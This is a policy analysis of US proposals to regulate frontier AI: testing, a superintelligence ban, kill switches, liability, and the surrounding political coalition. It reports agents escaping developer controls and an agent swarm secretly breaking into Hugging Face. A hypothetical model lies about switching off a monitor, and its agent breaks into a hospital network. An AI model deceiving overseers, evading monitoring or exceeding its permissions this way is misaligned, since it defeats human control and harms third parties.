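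If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to propose ways of "preventing or managing" its development, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law before the department could take over a company. Still, Hawley put the idea of public ownership into a bill eight months before Sanders proposed taking half of every large AI company. He also left open the possibility that superintelligence might be built under government control, which Sanders's later bill rules out.

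Soon after Hawley introduced the bill, the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News objected in its *Review* (2025) that compulsory disclosure with fines was already "a de facto regulatory scheme" and was certain to grow into active regulation. This is a fair prediction, since Hawley and Blumenthal clearly want the tests to lead to permanent rules. The bill provides no new money, however, so the Energy Department would have to pay for the testing out of its existing budget. Marsha Blackburn has adopted the same program in her own draft AI law, according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Blackburn.

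The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' controls and broke into other organizations' systems. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders in mid-September to press for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) was the first to report the letter, in which they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election.

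Senators were no more hopeful. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had not finished, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Blumenthal was still urging colleagues to support the bill at a hearing on September 30. The bill had not come to a vote by early December and will lapse in January.

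### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders announced his plan on September 3, 2026. In a post quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he described as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". He and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23.

The bill's definition is easier to meet than the one in the post. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model could outperform people at most tasks and still be worse than the best human experts at many of them. How many systems the bill covered would depend largely on whether regulators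 compared them with an average person or an expert.

Sanders and Casar seem to have started from Hawley's wording. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Hawley and Blumenthal had used nearly the same phrases a year earlier. The Sanders–Casar bill would require only this general ability, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill also requires that a system be able to work alone for long periods toward broad goals and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control.

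The ban would apply well before anyone built a superintelligence. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use a system that displayed even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. A ban that began only once superintelligence existed might come too late, because the system might be able to resist it.

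Meanwhile, the government would pause the development of "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more calculations. Stan reported that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the company would also have to submit a plan before it started developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor models throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

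Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

The new department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders told Cappelletti (2026) that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had been smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But the American pause would not wait for a treaty, which is the main point in the dispute over China.

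The sponsors defend the ban partly by citing the companies' promises. In their announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they note that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could not keep their systems safe. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Each company would decide for itself when to stop, while its competitors kept going. In the same announcement, Casar said that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". This is almost literally true at the federal level, since a food truck normally needs a permit before it can open, and a new model does not.

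Some employees of the companies agree with him. Cappelletti reported that several had endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. These few endorsements don't show what most AI researchers think, but these people have less to gain from exaggerating the danger than a politician does, and possibly a good deal to lose.

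### Kill switches

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower House bill in July. It would require the companies behind the most powerful models to have a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut a model down. In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit its model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for having no switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

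Moran's reason for supporting the bill is nearly the opposite of Sanders's reason for proposing a ban. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," he said, as long as people could still control it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would give the commerce secretary a similar emergency power.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted the companies to control the switch themselves. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that he planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. He was unsure whether anyone would object, but thought any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. Neither his bill nor Lieu and Moran's had become law by early December.

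Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed an even less restrictive bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams described it as a set of voluntary federal guidelines on how organizations can safely use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### Liability

Hawley also wants to use the courts. On September 29, 2026, he announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly, and users liable for deploying them recklessly. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to anyone who uses an agent to commit a crime. He chaired a Senate hearing on the subject the next day. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," and reports his argument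 that whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. Most of the other Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that victims could already sue under state law and that federal regulators could already act against unfair or deceptive practices. Hacking laws are harder to apply because prosecutors generally have to prove intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human criminals in mind. If nobody at the company intended a break-in and nobody asked the agent to commit one, it is unclear whose intent a prosecutor could prove. Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful.

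Hawley and Dick Durbin had already introduced a liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so that injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer over a defective design or a failure to warn. Plaintiffs would not have to prove recklessness, which makes the standard of proof lower than in the liability bill Hawley has since announced. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor in January.

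### One model under each design

Suppose Tamarack, an invented company, starts training a model in January with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. In March its engineers begin using the model internally. The model writes most of the code for its own successor, and during a safety test it lies about having switched off a monitoring tool. Tamarack decides the lie was a fluke and puts the model on sale in May. In June, a billing company tells an agent running on the model to collect missing records. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to get them and shuts down the emergency room.

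If the Hawley–Blumenthal program were already running, Tamarack would have to cooperate with the Energy Department from January. Government testers might well catch the model lying in March, and they would warn the company. But they could not stop Tamarack from using the model internally, and the government could block sales in May only by showing that the company had refused to take part or had withheld something the department asked for. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing firm Apollo Research, told Hawley's hearing that Congress should require evaluations during development and internal use, which the department could do under this bill.

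The Sanders–Casar bill would stop Tamarack much sooner. If the pause were in effect, the company could not start training in January, and the government would have to prove only the amount of computing power. After the pause, Tamarack would need a charter, and the department would see its plan before the work began. In March the model displays at least two of the listed traits, because it automates AI research and deceives people. Possessing it would then be illegal, even though it had harmed nobody and had never left the company's servers. Tamarack would also need the department's approval to sell the model in May.

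With the Lieu–Moran bill in force, Homeland Security might be able to act in March, but only if CISA had classed a lie about monitoring as a loss of control. It could act more easily in June, after the emergency room had closed. Under Kennedy's bill, Tamarack itself would have to decide whether to shut down a product that customers were paying for. A kill switch would work only on computers that Tamarack controlled, so it could not stop a stolen copy or one that the company had released for anyone to download.

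The liability bills would not let the government stop the model before June. Afterward the hospital could sue Tamarack, and perhaps the billing company. To win under Hawley's proposal, the hospital would have to show that Tamarack had been reckless, and the failed test in March would be its best evidence. Under the AI LEAD Act, the hospital could argue that the design was defective or that Tamarack had not warned its customers.

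| Design | Who could stop the model | Earliest point | Proof needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Federal government | Release in May | The company did not cooperate with testing |
| Sanders–Casar, during the pause | Federal government | Before training in January | Training would take 10²⁵ or more calculations |
| Sanders–Casar, after the pause | Department of AI | Before training in January | An unacceptable plan, or later a precursor trait |
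| Lieu–Moran | Homeland Security | March or June, depending on CISA's rules | An emergency such as loss of control |
| Kennedy | Tamarack | Any time | None |
| Liability bills | Nobody in advance, though a court could award damages | After the harm in June | Harm, plus recklessness or a defect |

The earlier the government acts, the less it can know about what a model will do. Sanders and Casar accept that the department would sometimes stop a model that would have been harmless. Under the liability bills, a company could release the model and pay only if it caused harm. This works tolerably well when the harm is the closure of an emergency room, but badly for the disasters Sanders fears. Nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for the damage from a global pandemic.

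A recklessness rule could also discourage careful testing. If Tamarack had never run the March test, the hospital would have found it harder to prove that the company knew of the danger. Hawley's two approaches would work better together than separately, because under his testing bill the Energy Department could run the test anyway and tell Tamarack the result.

### Would the ban outlaw existing models?

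Reason mainly objects that the list of precursor traits covers AI that companies already use. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' account the leading laboratories would be breaking the law on the day it took effect. Reason also cited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

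People could disagree about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but as Reason pointed out, a system that automates research would be illegal even if it did not speed the research up much.

Sanders could reply that this is the purpose of the ban, since a law that exempted present models would miss the danger if they already have the abilities that make superintelligence possible. "You don't just ease up on the gas pedal," he said of racing toward a cliff. "You hit the brakes." The department could also supervise the removal of a dangerous ability, so a company might be able to keep a modified version of its model.

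This reply fits less well with what Casar has said. He told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A small program that only reads X-rays would probably not be banned. But a general model that can help biologists design experiments can usually help AI researchers design theirs, and nobody can reliably remove one skill and keep the other. If the sponsors mean to spare such models, they need a threshold for each trait, such as a measured increase in the speed of research. Without these thresholds, the permanent ban could take away more of today's AI than the temporary pause would.

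Reason also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to people who were merely reckless. Hawley and Blumenthal used the same standard in the GUARD Act, but the criminal penalty there is a fine, and here it could be years in prison. An engineer who knows that a model writes much of the company's research code would find it hard to claim to be unaware of the risk.

In November Casar proposed a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI with little or no human direction. "Ban RSI," he wrote on X the day after METR's report. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on this alone would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans.

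Casar has not published such a bill. When his interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Sanders–Casar bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. A definition would be hard to write. If the law banned only self-improvement without human direction, a company could comply by having an engineer approve each step, even if the engineer no longer understood the work. If it banned any AI that made research much faster, Reason's objection would apply again. Congress could instead require people to review and approve every major training run, or limit how much of the work AI may do, but regulators would need to see what the laboratories were doing to enforce either rule.

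Casar has some reason to hope for Republican votes. Hawley's testing bill would require the Energy Department to report on models' "automated AI development capabilities", and his definition of superintelligence includes the ability to modify itself. Republicans who want human control of AI but reject a general pause could support a ban on this one practice. Sanders has kept to his broader demand, again urging Congress in a December 2 Senate floor speech to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

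### Who should hold the power

Conservative critics dislike the new department at least as much as the ban. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) called the AI industry a "convenient excuse" for a socialist senator to demand more government control. Reason mocked a plan to save humanity that required a new Cabinet department.

These remarks reflect a more serious worry, that a president could use the department to reward friendly companies or punish others. The department could grant or refuse charters, approve or block every advanced model and help send violators to prison, which would give it great power over a technology that many people use to get information. Republicans who think states have tried to force "ideological bias" into AI models would have reason to fear what a Democratic secretary might demand in return for approval.

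Progressives have reason to worry about this too. If the bill passed in 2027, Trump would nominate the first secretary, and he calls the danger from AI a hoax. Since the pause would end once the department was staffed and had set clear rules, his secretary could write lenient rules and end it early. A president who wanted a longer pause could extend it by leaving posts empty. Requiring the rules to meet standards set by Congress would reduce both risks, but it would also make the law slower to adapt to changes in the technology.

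Even with a willing president, a new agency takes time to set up. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it, and the Senate took two more years to confirm a director. A similar delay would pause the leading AI companies for several years.

Casar defends mandatory approval by arguing that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk were "not how this works in any other industry". That is an overstatement, since many industries set some of their own standards, but companies do need federal approval to sell a new drug or operate a nuclear power plant. The comparison supports giving some agency the power to approve AI models, though it does not show that the agency must be a new department.

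Hawley would avoid creating a new department by using the Energy Department, whose laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons. Lieu and Moran would use Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department. Congress could give any of these departments the approval power that Sanders and Casar want. An existing department would start faster than a new one, but other duties would compete for its attention, and the Commerce Department has a mission to promote American industry. Using an existing department also wouldn't satisfy everyone who fears government control, as the early objection to Hawley's bill shows.

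Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI takes the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban. Steinhauser credited Sanders and Casar with "taking superintelligence seriously" but said that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". He did not say which part went too far. In July he had praised Lieu and Moran's bill for closing a gap in the law, and in September he called for an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement on AI between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. He therefore probably objects to the United States imposing a ban and a pause alone, rather than to binding rules as such. Sanders will need allies like Steinhauser, a conservative campaigner who works on AI safety, to win any Republican votes.

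Sanders could answer that the measured proposals have not passed either, and that the companies keep building while Congress waits. But if the Hawley–Blumenthal bill required models to pass the Energy Department's tests before release, it would give the government most of the approval power in the Sanders–Casar plan without a pause or a new department. Steve Bannon, who wants mandatory testing and approval, is closer on this point to Sanders than to Hawley's bill as written.

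## Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

Steve Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence eleven months before Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released the statement in October 2025. The institute published a longer declaration of principles in March 2026, and on September 15 it brought Bannon and Sanders to the same stage in Washington for a conference called the Pro-Human Assembly.

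### The statement and the declaration

The October statement is a single sentence. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

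Bannon's signature does not commit him to the Sanders–Casar bill, because the bill's ban is permanent and the prohibition he endorsed could end one day. Signers also did not have to agree on what counts as superintelligence, who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or whether the United States should stop before China did.

The March declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), covers much more, with 33 principles under five headings that range from human control of AI to corporate accountability. Its backers settled the text in January 2026 at a meeting in New Orleans that The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* described as secret. The declaration repeats the call for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds that powerful systems must have an off switch and must not be able to improve themselves autonomously. Developers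 would be liable for defects, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm. Companies would have to test chatbots, "like drugs", for whether they increase suicidal thoughts, which the GUARD Act would not require.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, a press release from the institute (Hardin, 2026), listed the main supporters. On the right they included Bannon, Beck, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. On the left were the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, a group that supported Sanders's presidential campaigns. Sanders himself was not on the list.

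The signers now number 908 people and 313 organizations. One of them is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, so evidently someone who builds the technology can accept the wording. The press release lists the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute as a supporter, but in a separate statement the institute endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles and asked for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how companies develop AI.

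Several principles leave open the questions that divide the populists in Congress.

| Subject | What the signers agreed to | What they left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | No development without scientific consensus and public support | Who decides, and whether China must stop too |
| Oversight | Independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control | Which agency would do it, and whether states could add rules |
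| Democratic authority | Democratic support for decisions on how AI changes work and society, with no "unilateral" decree | Whether an elected president may act by executive order |
| Shared prosperity | Broad sharing of the benefits | Whether through taxes, stock, wages or lower prices |
| Children | No exploiting of children through emotional attachment | Whether to ban AI companions or give parents control |

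The declaration does not mention algorithmic discrimination, climate change, immigration or China. The two camps disagree about all four, so leaving them out made the text easier to sign. Legislators would find it harder to leave all four out of a bill.

### The week of the conference

In early September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation as a researcher at Anthropic. Reuters reported that one of his reasons was that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. On the weekend before the conference, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay promising to rein in work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could study the dangers. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that his two main reasons were that AI was becoming better at improving itself and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had worked together, undetected, to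 break into Hugging Face.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, both rivals of Anthropic, quickly endorsed the essay. Amodei also asked policymakers for transparency rules and outside audits. Those requests are close to the FRONTIER Act but well short of what Sanders wants.

On Monday, September 14, AI-related shares fell around the world, and Trump dismissed the existential fears about AI as "a hoax". In a series of social media posts, he rejected new federal guardrails, citing AI's importance to the economy and the American lead over China. Forlini (2026) wrote in the *Fortune* article *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration also feared a slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies had lifted.

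Speaker Mike Johnson was less dismissive than Trump. He said Congress would "potentially" have to impose guardrails, though writing a bill that could pass would take "some time". On the day of the conference, he ruled out a moratorium on development, which excludes the Sanders–Casar bill but not something like the FRONTIER Act.

### The speeches

Several hundred people attended the assembly, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The program covered more than superintelligence. Two parents described the conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves, the actress Ashley Judd spoke about AI's bias against women, and the institute's experts discussed automated weapons.

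Sanders spoke first and said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue, but "as American as apple pie". He described Congress as "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and Trump's "ignorance" on the subject as "truly embarrassing". Bannon spoke next, praised Sanders for "a great job of summarizing the risk", and acknowledged that the two had quite different opinions of the president.

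Bannon has criticized Trump's approach to AI, but he blames the technology companies for it, which lets him oppose the policy without breaking with the president. He has some evidence for this, since technology billionaires persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI in May, according to a headline in Fortune's *Steve Bannon* archive. But industry pressure cannot fully explain Trump's approach, because by September the heads of three leading AI companies were calling for a slower pace, and Trump rejected that too.

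The two men sounded most alike on the power of AI billionaires. Sanders complained that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon used a term Sanders often applies to the same people, saying Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". But they reacted differently to the executives' change of position. Sanders called the pledges from Anthropic and OpenAI "a start, but it's not enough", and told AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want strong guardrails. Bannon suspected the executives of using the crisis to pass the risk to the public while keeping the profits.

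Both men also fear that AI will hurt young people's job prospects. Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and make it harder for young people to find work. Bannon predicted in The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon* that the first jobs to go would be the entry-level administrative and technical ones that people usually hold in their twenties. He called himself a Luddite, meaning that he admired what the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s had tried to do.

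### Congress or the president

Bannon told the conference that "this is going to have to be executive action" because Congress would take too long. Sanders wants legislation.

Most of what Sanders proposes, including a new department, new taxes and prison terms, needs an act of Congress, where he has more influence than in the White House. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, he arranged a private briefing that month for senators of both parties, with speakers including Hinton and Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair. Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

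Bannon has influence mostly through Trump and Trump's voters. He distrusts federal agencies and in 2017 called for the "deconstruction of the administrative state", so it would be odd for him to want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Trump could restrain a few companies by order without creating a department, although federal officials would still have to test the models and enforce the order.

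Bannon's position is a little awkward because he signed the declaration, whose principle on democratic authority rejects "unilateral" government decrees on how AI transforms work and society. He could answer that voters elected Trump, but they had not chosen between Trump and a rival on this question, and on September 14 Trump took the opposite side from Bannon.

The executive branch began to act on AI risk that autumn. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that the government's new Super Intelligence Force had held its first meeting. The force commissioned a report on the dangers of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents. These steps fall far short of the mandatory testing and approval Bannon wants, but they came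 while the House was away campaigning.

Neither man can get everything he wants by his own route. Existing export laws let the president restrict chip sales to China, but a lasting requirement that American companies get approval for their models would almost certainly need a statute. Sanders wants a treaty with China, which only the president can negotiate.

### A treaty with China or a quarantine

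Opponents of a slowdown say it would let China take the lead. Sanders and Bannon give opposite answers to this objection.

Sanders urged Trump to use his summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty under which both countries would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had been trying to build support for cooperation since at least April, when he held a public discussion with American and Chinese scientists. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized him for including the Chinese scientists. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Working with China fits his kind of populism, which opposes the owners of AI companies, because Chinese workers have as much to fear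 from automation as American workers do.

Bannon told the assembly that the United States should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before it turned to domestic rules. He wanted "no chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon sees the party as an enemy to weaken by any economic means available. At the National Conservatism Conference, he urged Trump to cut off China's supply of Iranian oil, according to The Gazette.

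Yet Bannon does not accept the companies' argument about China. In his Harvard interview he complained that "the oligarchs" used the Chinese threat to justify growing larger, escaping antitrust enforcement and asking for a $500 billion bailout. A quarantine would help him answer them, because American companies would have less reason to hurry if China could not get American chips.

The two policies are easier to combine than the speeches suggest. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union while Ronald Reagan negotiated the nuclear treaty that Sanders admires. The export ban in Sanders's own data center bill would at first cut off China's access to American AI chips, much as Bannon wants, but China could regain access by passing laws like those Sanders wants in the United States.

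A combined policy could work the same way. The United States would keep its most advanced chips from China but offer to sell some if China accepted a pause and let inspectors check compliance. The restrictions would give China a reason to sign and limit how far it could get ahead if it cheated.

This would require concessions from both men. Bannon would have to be willing to lift the quarantine in exchange for an agreement, because China gains nothing from signing if the restrictions are permanent. He would also have to allow some contact between American and Chinese experts, since nobody can verify a pause without it. Sanders would have to accept economic pressure on a country he wants as a partner. China might respond by making more of its own chips, which would gradually weaken both the pressure and the limits on cheating.

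The order of events would be harder to settle. Bannon wants the quarantine "today" and domestic regulation afterward, while the Sanders–Casar pause would start at once, whatever China did. Smugglers will always get some chips through, so under Bannon's plan an opponent of regulation could argue for years that the quarantine was not yet complete. A compromise would need a fixed date for domestic rules to begin, even if smugglers were still getting chips through.

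Trump has shown little interest in either man's whole plan, and Forlini reported that he was quick to reject an international slowdown.

### Who organizes and pays for the alliance

The Future of Life Institute gathered the signatures for both documents, brought together the people who drafted the declaration, and hosted the assembly. In early 2026 it started an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. It works with politicians in both camps. Tegmark spoke at Sanders's briefing, and in March Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counselors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. The institute's largest known donor, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. Transformer, the newsletter for which Hashim and Irwin write, disclosed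 in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that the institute also funds the newsletter's publisher.

Some of the conservative groups have similar origins. Humans First, chaired by the former Tea Party leader Amy Kremer, grew out of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group that has had ties to effective altruism, according to Mickle. Effective altruism is a movement founded by Oxford philosophers. Its members try to do the most good with their money and careers, and many work on AI safety because they think advanced AI might destroy humanity. Mickle reported that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had funded some of the groups that new activists were joining, but he did not say whether either had funded Humans First.

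Religious and family groups have their own reasons for criticizing AI. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Many Christians object to this on religious grounds, whether or not they expect AI to cause a disaster.

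The administration has attacked effective altruism. "Americanism, not effective altruism," the Pentagon posted in mid-September, and Michael, who was soon to oversee incident reporting, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Industry figures have dismissed the backlash as paranoia spread by "doomers". A more careful version of the charge is that a small network of donors, worried about extinction, recruited pastors and populists to make an unusual concern look popular. Some evidence supports this, since one institute organized the statement, the declaration and the conference. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which gives conservatives another reason to be suspicious.

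Opinion polls are the main reply to this charge. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. This is weak evidence, because the institute also promotes the principles and few people would choose "lightly regulated" over "humans in charge". Independent polls are more convincing. A *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a figure Sanders quotes in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*.

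Donors and researchers may have helped to spread those fears, and the AI companies' own executives certainly did, but people still hold them. Some conservatives were worried before the institute collected their signatures. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, helped Beck write a 2023 book warning that automation could disrupt the workforce faster than society could adapt. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, Kendal wrote that he shared almost all of Sanders's fears but remained reluctant to call for new regulations.

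Some local activists with sincere concerns about AI work with donor-funded groups. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, became worried after an AI companion nearly destroyed a friend's marriage. He invited the leader of the Alliance for Secure AI's advocacy arm, which has some donors with ties to effective altruism, to speak at his church. He has since spoken at other churches and helped write materials on AI for religious leaders. The donors did not cause his concern, but they probably helped him reach more people. In Boise, Idaho, the musician Jack Gardner and his wife Cathryn, a teacher, started a local branch of PauseAI after he found that AI companies had used copyrighted music. PauseAI also has some funding from effective altruists. The Boise branch was small in April, with 10 volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition.

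Opponents of regulation have rich donors too, so an objection to outside money would apply to both sides. Mickle reported that the AI industry had put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs, many times the cost of the institute's advertising campaign.

The donors' influence is clearer in the alliance's priorities than in its existence. Data centers have probably brought more Americans to public meetings about AI than any other issue, and Sanders and Josh Hawley both want to halt their construction. But the declaration opens with human control and a prohibition on superintelligence, and none of its 33 principles mentions data centers, water or electricity bills.

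## AI in the 2026 midterm elections and the incoming Congress

Data centers were one of the most discussed topics of the 2026 campaign for Congress, along with Trump, the cost of living and corruption, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). On November 3 Democrats won both chambers. Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Candidates did talk about AI, but it is harder to show that it decided many votes.

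### What Americans tell pollsters

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

The share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, when 9% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026). An earlier survey reported by The Blaze found that half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The parties may be diverging, since Pew reported in September that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI and its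 effect on jobs.

It is hard to tell from the 91% figure which rules people want, because respondents could take "guardrails" to mean Sanders's ban on superintelligence or the industry-drafted rules that Senator Thom Tillis preferred. Polls on overriding state laws are more specific, but advocacy groups paid for some of the best-known ones, including the 2025 survey in which 59% of voters opposed a ten-year ban. None of the pollsters asked people to rank AI against other issues or to say whether they would give anything up for slower progress.

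Members of Congress divide over AI differently from voters. Newsweek scored every member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) and found the two parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Yet exit polls confirmed that most Republican voters do not want a data center nearby. Data centers are probably the AI issue on which Republican politicians are furthest from their own voters.

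### Two networks and their money

Two networks of super PACs accounted for most of the AI-related election spending. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing, supports light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

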